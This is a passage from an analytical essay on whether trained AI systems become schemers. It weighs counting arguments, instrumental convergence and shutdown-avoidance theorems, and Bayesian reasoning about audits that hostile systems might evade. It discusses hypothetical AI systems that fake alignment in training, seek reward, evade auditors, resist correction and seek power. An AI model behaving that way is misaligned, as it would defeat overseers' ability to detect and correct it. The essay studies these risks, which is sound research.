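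Their last example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection can't favor one goal over the other where most black dots are flies, and Fodor took this as an objection to Darwin. Belrose and Pope reply that there is no precise inner goal for selection to produce. Frogs eat well enough without one, and training likewise only has to produce systems that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet.

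Saying that a frog aims to catch flies may be enough in its usual environment, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at black pellets flicked past it. For an AI system, the corresponding change is a real chance to take power, which ordinary training doesn't include. A reductionist about goals can still ask what the system is disposed to do when it has that chance, and that question is as hard as the one about its goals.

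Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that goals explain at least some human behaviour fairly robustly. For example, he buys a plane ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he has some representation of that aim and of how the ticket serves it. He argued that an AI system that plans like this has goals in more than a loose sense, but agreed that scheming would be a much weirder hypothesis for a system that doesn't plan this way. Belrose answered that she and Pope had not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals, and that they attacked goal realism only to rule out Huemer's approach.

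The objection does weaken the strict argument. The argument's long list of alternatives (paperclips, staples, happiness) consists of things that could fill a goal slot in a system. If a system is closer to a bundle of habits, the list doesn't describe the ways training could turn out, and we can learn little from its length.

### Counting programs instead of functions

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who has made counting arguments himself, objected that the parody relies on counting functions, meaning complete assignments of answers to questions. He thinks counting functions is never sound, and that a sound argument would rely on counting the programs that compute those functions, or the settings of a network's connection strengths (its parameters). Many programs compute the same function, and far more programs compute a simple function than a complicated one.

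Suppose every program is 20,000 bits long. A program that adds might need 1,000 of them. The other 19,000 can be anything, because the program never uses them, so 2^19,000 programs add correctly. Storing the 992 training answers takes about 14,000 bits, or perhaps 15,000 with instructions for looking them up. That leaves 5,000 free bits, so 2^5,000 programs memorise. The programs that add outnumber those that memorise by 2^14,000 to one. Except for the size of the stored answers, these numbers are invented, but the example shows how counting programs can predict that networks generalise.

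Favoring simple specifications may still lead to strange goals. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay compares two specifications, "The goal is helpfulness" and "The goal is". The shorter one leaves its ending to chance, and nearly all the possible endings are bad. On this view, counting goals and appealing to simplicity are the same argument, and it doesn't imply that networks should overfit.

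Another participant in that discussion asked what the counting still adds to the argument. We can infer from the number of losing lottery tickets that ours will probably lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%, even though most possible values are not. Once we have reason to think some possibilities are more probable than others, their probabilities matter as much as their number.

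Belrose made a similar point to Hubinger. She said that a correct argument would weight the possibilities by the known distribution from which developers draw a network's starting parameters. Because those weights would come from how people build networks rather than from ignorance, she wouldn't call it a counting argument, though she allowed that this might be a difference over words. Hubinger conceded that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to carry out such a count effectively. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise objects that a count of goals is invalid until somebody ties it to what neural networks tend to learn.

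Scherlis and Belrose (2025) began this measurement in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They estimated the chance that randomly drawn parameters would give a network that behaves almost exactly like a particular trained one. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, their estimate was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They then compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one, trained to do badly on new images. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied less of the parameter space, so a random draw would be less likely to hit it. Earlier in training the order was reversed, but the final result fits Hubinger's account of why the overfitting parody fails.

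Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of two image classifiers doesn't show which goals are common. They think training is unlikely to pick networks strictly in proportion to the parameter space they occupy, and they say even weaker versions of this idea need more research. Their classifiers also gave different answers to new images, whereas a schemer and an honest system might give the same answers throughout testing. The comparison can't show which of those two systems takes up more space.

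### Bob's dinner and a thousand suspects

Carlsmith's own reply leaves aside exactly what we should count. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican and one Indian, and we know nothing about his tastes. The probability that he ate Chinese food is 1,000/1,101, or 91%, if every restaurant is equally likely, but 1/3 if every cuisine is. Carlsmith says only that the probability is "hefty", and he would find it strange to be confident that Bob ate something else.

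Someone who can't decide between the two methods could weight them equally and get 62%. Equal weighting has no special justification, and a longer list of cuisines would lower the average. But any weighting gives an answer between 33% and 91%, far above 0.1%.

The week before, Bob could have gone to one of 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses or one escape room, and he went golfing. Someone counting the options would have guessed a cinema. Carlsmith doesn't think we can learn much from this about where Bob will eat dinner. We would have learned something about his taste in food if we had seen him hunt for a Mexican restaurant in another city full of Chinese ones. Carlsmith regards the overfitting parody in much the same way as the golf example. It was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had trained large networks. We have since learned that it rarely happens because of what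 training favours, but that doesn't mean we should ignore the number of possibilities whenever we are ignorant.

So it matters whether overfitting and scheming are related. They seem at least somewhat related, since both concern what a network does in situations it hasn't met. But Carlsmith asks what networks that generalise have in common with honest systems but not with schemers. If the answer is that they behave consistently on old and new examples, schemers are arguably consistent too, because they pursue the same long-term goal in both. If the answer is simplicity, schemers might even be simpler than honest systems.

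Belrose and Pope do suggest some features of deep networks that would make scheming less likely. They say that deep networks work like collections of shallower ones, which would make a schemer's long chains of if-then reasoning hard to carry out. They also say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle sign that nobody is watching. Both suggestions now look weaker than they did in 2024. Models can carry out long chains of reasoning by writing out the steps, and in peralice's quick experiment, adding one line to the prompt made a model cheat far less often. The model wasn't scheming, but its behaviour changed a lot in response to a small cue.

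Carlsmith also challenges Belrose and Pope to say how anyone should reason without something like indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, most people would put the probability that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass at about 1 in 1,000. Belrose and Pope say equal probabilities work for coins and dice because people design them to behave that way, but nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be the murderer.

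They could answer that the list of residents isn't arbitrary, because each resident is a separate person who could have committed the murder. We also know enough about murder to think that most facts about Mr Snodgrass have no bearing on whether he did it. If we learned that he was the victim's husband, we would no longer give every resident the same probability. Preferences for paperclips and for staples are not separate candidates in this way, because training might produce both, neither, or something that no such list includes.

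This answer explains why counting suits the town better than an AI system, but it doesn't justify a low credence in scheming. Someone who rejects the count still needs a starting probability, and 0.1% needs support just as 25% does. Belrose and Pope offer two kinds of support, the failure of the arguments for scheming and a few brief remarks about what is easy for networks to learn. If those arguments fail, we lose a reason for a high probability, but support for a confident low one has to come from the remarks.

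### Greenland, blobs and legs

In May 2026, a participant in an online forum started a new discussion of the question by comparing counting goals to drawing a map. An AI system is enormously complicated, and a list of goals simplifies it, much as the Mercator projection flattens the globe and makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa. The share of the list taken up by one kind of goal may depend more on how the list simplifies the system than on the system itself. Bertrand's chord problem has three answers for the same reason.

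A critic answered that the choice of projection hardly matters, because almost no way of spreading our uncertainty over possible minds gives a large share to minds that value human happiness. To make friendly goals probable, we would have to build a lot of specific information into the starting probabilities. The critic imagined every possible setting of a gigantic network's parameters. A tiny fraction of the settings would produce a superintelligent system, and only a vanishingly small fraction of those systems would be friendly.

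The author called the claim about "almost all" projections a counting argument about counting arguments, but accepted the gigantic network as a more reasonable starting point and responded with an analogy to genomes. Of all the possible genomes that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Someone reasoning from the count would expect intelligent animals to be legless, yet evolution has produced legs easily. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, draws a similar comparison with creationists, who count the possible proteins or DNA sequences, note that very few would work, and conclude that evolution couldn't have produced them.

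This is a good answer to anyone who infers improbability from rarity alone, but friendliness may not be like legs. Animals used their legs in every generation, so selection acted on the legs themselves. Training acts on what a system does under supervision, where a schemer does as well as a friendly system. The post claims only that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a selection process that reliably yields systems that don't kill us.

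By the end, the author and the critic held fairly similar views. The author granted that counts provide some evidence, but said they provide less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. The critic, using numbers made up for illustration, put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at about 1 in 10^9999, and the chance after training at perhaps 50%. On those figures, the estimate for a trained network depends almost entirely on what we believe about training.

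### What training seems to favour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists three kinds of motivation that could do as well as possible in training: fitness-seeking, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together earn full reward. Fitness-seeking, which includes reward-seeking, means pursuing whatever leads developers to keep and use the system. The motivations that developers intend often do slightly worse, because a system can score higher by exploiting graders' mistakes. Reward alone doesn't determine which of the three kinds training produces, so the essay also discusses other influences.

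| Influence | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Number of possible goals | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| Saving parameters | Schemers and fitness-seekers over patchworks |
| Saving time on reasoning | Patchworks over fitness-seekers, and both over schemers |
| Loss of abilities that training never uses | Reward-seekers over schemers |
| Imitation of human writing, and instructions from developers | Intended motivations |
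| Developers' checks before release | Intended motivations, but also schemers good enough to pass |

The number of goals is thus one of several influences, and the essay doesn't measure any of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it takes no unnecessary reasoning. A schemer has to reason from its long-term goal to the usefulness of reward before it turns to the task.

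Schemers might make up for their extra reasoning by having simpler goals, since many possible goals could lead to scheming. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent ideas as complicated as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such ideas. Then honesty takes up at most a millionth of its parameters. The real saving is probably smaller, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. He therefore guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though both may be too small to matter.

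The goal that training produces may also depend on where training starts. A system that has the goal of getting gold coins in this episode might need only a small change to pursue gold coins for all time, and because there are so many schemers' goals, at least one is likely to be a small change away. But training has pushed the system towards the intended goal from the beginning, so that goal, or one much like it, is probably a small change away too. If the system is a set of disorganized habits that all concern the current episode, it would need extensive changes to become a long-term planner.

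In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, described by a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, a system learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right, and ignored the coin when the researchers put it elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the system go for the coin. Countless other goals would have fitted the new levels equally well, so counting goals would not have predicted that such a small change would work. But this system was far too simple to scheme. If a system can scheme, nearly every long-term goal fits all of its training, because the system would serve that goal by giving the answer the trainers want.

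The experiment gave OpenAI's o3, a much more capable model, contrasting beliefs about its grader. These beliefs influenced the later version of o3 far more than the earlier one. More capabilities training therefore seems to have made the model more motivated by what the grader rewards, which is evidence against the assumption that training simply produces the intended motivation. However, the experiment can't distinguish reward-seeking from scheming.

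The motivations that training favours may also change later. Redwood Research warns that fitness-seeking motivations are unstable and could develop into coordinated, long-term misalignment during deployment, for example as copies of a system influence one another through shared context. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the original model leaves out how a system's motivations might change when it reflects on them. Neither process has to follow the balance of pressures in training.

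### How much credence a count can support

The strict argument doesn't establish that scheming is the likely result. It depends on the assumption that training is roughly equally likely to produce any of the systems that get high reward, which nobody has shown. The overfitting case shows that counting functions can be badly misleading. Counting parameter settings would be better, but no one yet knows how to do this for motivations.

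The hazy argument supports a weaker conclusion. If scheming is a good strategy for many long-term goals, it wouldn't take a freak accident for training to produce a schemer, as it would to produce a system that wants its makers to get a raise. That is a reason not to start with a credence in scheming as low as 0.1%. It doesn't settle whether to start at 5% or 25%, and choosing either figure relies on a judgement about training.

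Even this much matters in the deployment example. Suppose for simplicity that only a schemer would be hostile. At Carlsmith's 25%, full deployment is worth −15 and limited deployment 2.5. At Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, full deployment is worth 9.9 and limited deployment 5.99. A developer who can't tell which figure is right might average them, weighting each by how much she trusts it. She should then prefer limited deployment if she gives Carlsmith's figure more than about 18% of the weight. So she should deploy the system fully only if she is fairly sure that the critics are right about scheming, and the failure of the strict argument isn't enough to make her sure.

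Direct evidence about training could quickly overturn the hazy argument, as Carlsmith accepts. Researchers might find that the extra reasoning a schemer needs greatly reduces its reward, or that honest systems occupy far more of parameter space than schemers that behave the same way. Suppose a developer starts with a 25% credence that her system is scheming, then obtains a result that is ten times as probable if it is honest as if it is scheming. The odds of scheming fall from 1:3 to 1:30, so her credence drops to about 3.2%, and full deployment scores higher, at 6.8 to 5.5. An equally strong result in the other direction would raise her credence to about 77%, and she should delay.

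## Predicting behaviour without knowing the goals

The hazy counting argument works only if scheming is a good strategy for many different long-term goals. An older argument supports that condition. Some steps help with almost any goal, so we can predict that a capable agent will take them without knowing what it ultimately wants. If this is right, a developer who knows nothing about her system's goals could still have grounds for expecting it to seek power.

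### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom divides the argument into two theses. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent's intelligence and its final goal can vary independently, so that almost every pairing of the two is possible. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent system could have no final goal except calculating the digits of pi. The thesis covers which combinations are possible, but not which ones developers are likely to produce.

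According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better, having better technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources forever. After making them, it could use more resources to count them again and again, as long as it could get those resources without giving anything up and had nothing better to do.

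People could threaten such an agent, and they are made of matter it could use. Bostrom grants that a system seeking digits of pi might serve people well as long as doing so yields the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he treats the two theses as reasons to think catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine.

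He also lists exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence itself, and one that faces rivals of similar strength may find that expansion takes too many resources. An agent might even adopt a new final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Convergence is one of three ways he gives to predict what a superintelligence will do. The other two depend on how it was made. If its designers are competent, we can predict that it will pursue the goal they gave it, and if they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives.

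### Four outcomes

Uncertainty about an agent's goals can itself support a prediction about its behaviour. Suppose an agent has a fixed option, which leads to outcome A, and an open option, which lets it choose later among B, C and D. Nobody knows how it ranks the four outcomes, and each of the 24 possible rankings is equally likely. The agent takes the fixed option if it ranks A first, which it does in six of the rankings. It takes the open option in the other 18, a probability of 3/4. If the open option offered a choice of 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%.

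Now suppose that one option leads to a choice between A and B, and the other to a choice between C and D. The agent's favourite outcome is equally likely to be in either pair, so each option has a probability of 1/2 and we can't predict which one the agent will choose. The prediction in the first case came from the way the options were arranged.

The 3/4 also depended on how we divided up the outcomes, as results that assume equal probabilities usually do. If A covers three outcomes, and the agent can choose among them too, the 3/4 falls to 1/2. The agent also gave up and risked nothing by taking the open option, whereas an agent usually has to give something up or risk something to get more power.

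### Useful to have, rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that the convergence thesis conflates the claim that power or money would be useful to an agent with the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Gathering resources first would delay an agent that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Some people reply that acquiring power or resources would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about its desires, which anyone who accepts orthogonality should be wary of doing.

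He then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. He uses "world" to mean a complete way things might turn out, including what the agent does. He assumes that the value the agent places on a world has the same average for every world, is as likely to be above that average as below it by the same amount, and tells us nothing about the value it places on other worlds. It follows that, for any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. When there are three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to be the one the agent prefers most, and Gallow finds three biases of this kind.

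The agent is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result has the value of that result. An act that might lead to any of four worlds, with equal probability, has the average of their values, which varies only half as much if those values follow a normal distribution. It is therefore less often the best or the worst act available.

There is also a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it choose the first prize. Even if it cares about the change itself, it keeps its desires in two of its three possible futures, so if every ranking of the three is equally likely, it keeps them with probability 2/3. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons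 a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. Gallow's result may survive this objection, because his agent compares the futures before any change, using the desires it has then. But he claims the result only for many simple decisions, not for all of them.

The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later, as in the four-outcome case. This is different from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

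Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or resources. The biases he does find are also weaker than "likely" suggests. With *n* acts to choose from, a bias towards one means that its probability is above 1/*n*. If there are 20 acts, a bias might raise the probability of one from 5% to 8%, which leaves a 92% chance that the agent does something else. Gallow compares this to asking people for a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

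These biases also don't obviously favour getting rid of people. A world without people might offer fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. A plan to eliminate people might also leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how they responded.

A commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, argued that most agents with random desires would begin by gaining technology and resources, because these would give them more control later. Gallow replied that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. He agreed that more plans begin with such steps, but said that these plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example. The commenter answered that comparing plans in pairs hides the convergence, because nearly all the best plans might begin by improving technology even if any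 two plans are equally likely to be preferred. The four-outcome case shows that this is possible. The agent can take A, or take the open option and then B, C or D. Any two of these four plans are equally likely to be preferred, yet three of them begin with the open option. The commenter also described a version of the example in which better technology makes later actions stronger without making them more numerous or less predictable, so neither of Gallow's biases would apply. The commenter's reply seems a fair answer to the claim about pairs of plans, but the convergence now depends on an assumption about what technology does.

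### Power that is worth having whatever the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the agent's desires and finds somewhat more support for convergence. He represents the agent's goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. To model ignorance of the goal, he draws the function from a probability distribution that is symmetric and regular. Symmetric means that swapping the values of any outcomes doesn't change the probability, so no outcome is favoured in advance. Regular means that the distribution rules out no region of possible values. He excludes agents that value every outcome equally. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

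Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A kind of power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. These claims must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions. One range can be wider than another in several ways, which give different results.

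| What the more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | Strict |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery the other offers, and more, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

Tarsney finds a stronger case than Gallow did for expecting an agent to favour survival. Tarsney suggests, with some idealisation, that staying alive offers an agent everything death does and more, because a living agent can also do nothing. In Gallow's model, being dead and being alive but idle are different worlds, and an agent with random desires might care about the difference. Tarsney's treatment seems more natural for a system that only wants digits of pi, but if we know nothing about a system's goals,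 we can't assume it is like that.

Real choices usually close off some possibilities and open others, so Tarsney asks whether any measure of power ranks every pair of positions. He proves that no complete ranking can be convergent in his sense. Suppose again that there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. An agent that is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, can expect a value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, can expect 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. So which position a random agent is more likely to prefer depends on how common each kind of agent is, and we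 don't know that if we know nothing about agents' goals.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for any goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, though an agent might still turn it down if getting it meant giving up a lot, or if it could already expect to do very well. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for prediction in a world of many competing powers, like the present one.

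He leaves the exact probabilities to later research, but they are easy to calculate under an assumption he mentions. It is that the value of each outcome is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An agent can choose freely among *m* outcomes, or it can make a bid for power. The bid succeeds with probability *q* and then lets the agent choose among *n* other outcomes, while failure is worth 0. The agent makes the bid if *q* times the value of the best of the *n* outcomes is greater than the value of the best of the *m*, which has probability *q*^*m* × *n*/(*n* + *m*). With *q* = 1, *m* = 1 and *n* = 3, this gives the 3/4 from the earlier case. The table shows the results when success would open up 1,000 outcomes.

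| Chance that the bid succeeds | Agent has 1 outcome without it | 3 outcomes | 10 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 95% | 85% | 59% |

An agent with decent alternatives and a 50% chance of failure will rarely bid for power, even though success would open up far more outcomes than it has now. If the same agent is nearly sure to succeed, it will usually try. So the prediction depends a great deal on the agent's chance of success and on what it would give up. Developers can influence both without knowing its goals.

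An agent can also seek power without taking it from people. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Theorems about shutdown

The best-known formal results on this subject are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2021). The paper models an agent that moves among a finite number of states and gets a fixed reward in each. In one example, the agent can enter either of two rooms, where it can keep moving between states, or a shutdown state, which it can never leave. If it gets a reward of 3 for being shut down and at most 2 anywhere else, it shuts itself down. If we swap the 3 with the reward for a state in one of the rooms,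 it goes to that room. The paper's results imply that at least as many ways of reassigning the rewards favour a room as favour shutdown, because the rooms contain more possible futures. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't choose optimally, if changing their settings can redirect them towards other outcomes. Turner (2022) takes such theorems to suggest that, since most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction".

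The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this goes too far. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he accepts Gallow's distinction between what would help an agent and what it is likely to pursue, but adds that an argument for catastrophe needs a third, much stronger claim, that agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which is much less extreme than taking control of the world.

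He also shows how easily the result can be reversed. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour going there, so developers could remove the danger by telling their systems about Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed to work without one. The result again depends on how outcomes are divided, as it did when dividing A into three reduced 3/4 to 1/2.

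Thorstad made several of these points in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), which also discusses a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In that model, an agent strips resources from any region of the universe it doesn't care about if it can use them elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to how he treats coffee beans every morning. He also points out that the designers could simply make the agent care a lot about the region where people live.

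The 2026 paper also criticises the informal argument that misaligned systems will seek catastrophic power. Thorstad accepts that we should expect some misalignment, but even a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, and the argument requires one that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people. He doubts that mistakes in training will produce such a system, because language models understand moral reasons. When he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

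This is weak evidence about motivation. The simulations of Mythos 5's attack showed that a system can give the right answer about a harm and still cause it, as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. But Thorstad's point about degree holds, since neither case shows a system willing to disempower humanity.

### Goals as a random draw

Gallow and Tarsney model ignorance of an agent's goals by treating the goals as random, but neither defends this as an account of real systems. Gallow assumes it for the sake of argument, and remarks that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have any of the countless other possible desires. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

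Thorstad objects that we can infer little from the number of goals a system might have had about how easily it could have had them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives somebody who enjoys robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of reassigning his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. How easily an AI system could have had other goals depends on its training, and whether training resembles random sampling was also a problem for the counting argument.

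The particular assumptions are doubtful as well. Another commenter on Gallow's draft objected that an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly, so their values won't be independent. In the four-outcome case, if B, C and D are so alike that the agent values them almost equally, the open option is hardly better than a single outcome, and the probability of choosing it falls from 3/4 towards 1/2. Tarsney's argument doesn't need independence, but it does need symmetry, which implies that a system is as likely to place a high value on human extinction as on human flourishing. That is hard to believe of a system that developers trained on human writing and then rewarded for being helpful. Dropping symmetry doesn't make the system safe, however, since training could also produce a stronger desire for power than choosing its values at random would.

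Tarsney sets out a more modest argument from convergence, without fully endorsing it. If most possible goals would lead a capable agent to seek power, and it is hard to give a system the goals its developers intend, then nobody should be extremely confident before deployment that a new system won't seek power. This argument requires only some credence that training has failed to shape the system's goals, and it is consistent with Gallow's point that a bias can fall well short of "likely".

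In the deployment example, let *r* be the developer's credence that training has failed in this way, so that her system's goals can fairly be described as a random draw. Suppose that a system with random goals would make a bid for power at people's expense with probability *s*, and that the system is benign if training has not failed in this way. Then *p* is *r* × *s*, and full deployment is no longer the best option once *p* exceeds 0.047. If full deployment gave the system a 95% chance of success and it had three outcomes to choose from anyway, *s* would be 85% according to the table, and the developer should reject full deployment if *r* is above about 5.5%. If the chance of success were only 50%, *s* would be 12%, and *r* would have to reach almost 40% before she should reject it.

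## When a failure to find out is itself evidence

A developer who wants better grounds for *p* than a guess about training can ask auditors to examine her system. They may test its behaviour, read its written reasoning and study its network, and still be unable to say whether it is benign or hostile. Their failure to reach an answer is evidence that the system is hostile if hostile systems leave auditors without an answer more often than benign systems do. If both kinds do so equally often, the failure is not evidence either way.

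This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, which is easiest to use with odds. A credence of 0.10 that the system is hostile means odds of 1 to 9. After an observation, we multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the system is hostile, divided by its probability if the system is benign. A ratio of 3 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 9, a credence of 0.25. A ratio of 1 leaves the credence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

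If finding something would be evidence for a hypothesis, then looking for it and failing to find it must be evidence against that hypothesis, though sometimes very weak evidence. The slogan "absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence", which the philosopher Elliott Sober examined in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), is therefore strictly false. Suppose that finding a fossil intermediate in form between two living species would be evidence that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one is then evidence that they don't. But few animals leave fossils and people find few of those, so a search would probably fail even if the ancestor existed. If it would succeed one time in 100 with a common ancestor and never without one, a failed search has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 for common ancestry, so treating it as no evidence at all would cause little error.

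Sober also discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's story of a net that can't hold small fish. Someone who catches only large fish with it has learned nothing about whether the lake contains small ones. Similarly, a developer learns nothing about whether her system is hostile from a test that gives the same results for hostile and benign systems. If she hasn't investigated at all, she would be equally ignorant whatever the system was like, so her ignorance also has a likelihood ratio of 1. Her failure to find out is informative only if she used a test that should have settled the question, and even then she needs to know which kind of system is more likely to make that test inconclusive.

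### Three audits

Suppose the developer's credence that her system is hostile is 0.10 before any audit, and imagine 1,000 systems like hers, of which 100 are hostile.

In an *evasion audit*, hostile systems tend to keep the auditors from reaching a verdict. The result is inconclusive for 90% of hostile systems (90) and 30% of benign ones (270), so an inconclusive result raises her credence that the system is hostile to 90/360, or 0.25. The auditors reach a verdict on the other 640 systems, 10 of which are hostile, so learning only that they had reached a verdict would have lowered her credence to about 0.016. The average of the two credences, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 0.10. No audit can be expected to raise credence on average, so anyone who treats an inconclusive result as evidence of hostility must treat the news that the auditors reached a verdict as evidence against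 it.

A *blind audit* is inconclusive equally often for hostile and benign systems, say half the time. That leaves 50 hostile systems and 450 benign ones without a verdict, so her credence that the system is hostile stays at 0.10, however hard the auditors worked.

A *weak audit* always gives a result, but 70% of benign systems pass and so do 60% of hostile ones. Of the 690 systems that pass, 60 are hostile, so a pass lowers her credence that a system is hostile only from 0.1 to about 0.087.

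| Result | Likelihood ratio | New credence | Full deployment | Limited deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion audit, inconclusive | 3 | 0.25 | −15 | 2.5 |
| Blind audit, inconclusive | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Weak audit, pass | 0.86 | 0.087 | 1.3 | 4.8 |

Limited deployment is the best option in every row. Six passes in a row on weak audits would bring her credence down to about 0.042, low enough for full deployment, but only if the results were independent. A system that got through one audit by pretending would probably get through the other five the same way.

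The developer can't tell from an inconclusive report alone whether the audit could have detected hostility, so she has to ask why the auditors got no answer. If they ran out of time, the audit probably couldn't have detected it. If the system's written reasoning kept contradicting what it did, she may have more cause for concern. She could also run the audit on systems researchers had deliberately trained to be hostile and see how often it detected their hostility, though a system that became hostile by accident might hide it differently.

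Learning that a test doesn't distinguish hostile systems from benign ones can also raise a credence by cancelling earlier reassurance. Suppose benign systems pass a test 95% of the time and the developer believes that hostile ones pass only 20% of the time. A pass lowers her credence that her system is hostile from 0.10 to 0.023, and she chooses full deployment. If she then learns that hostile systems also pass 95% of the time, she should return to 0.10 and to limited deployment. She has no new evidence that her system is hostile, but she has lost her reason for confidence in it. A developer who starts at 0.04 and learns that her tests have the same flaw should therefore raise that credence if it relied on the tests, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

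### Whether friendliness is evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motivations, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that anyone could dismiss any behaviour this way. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be trying to poison everybody, but nobody takes the second possibility seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

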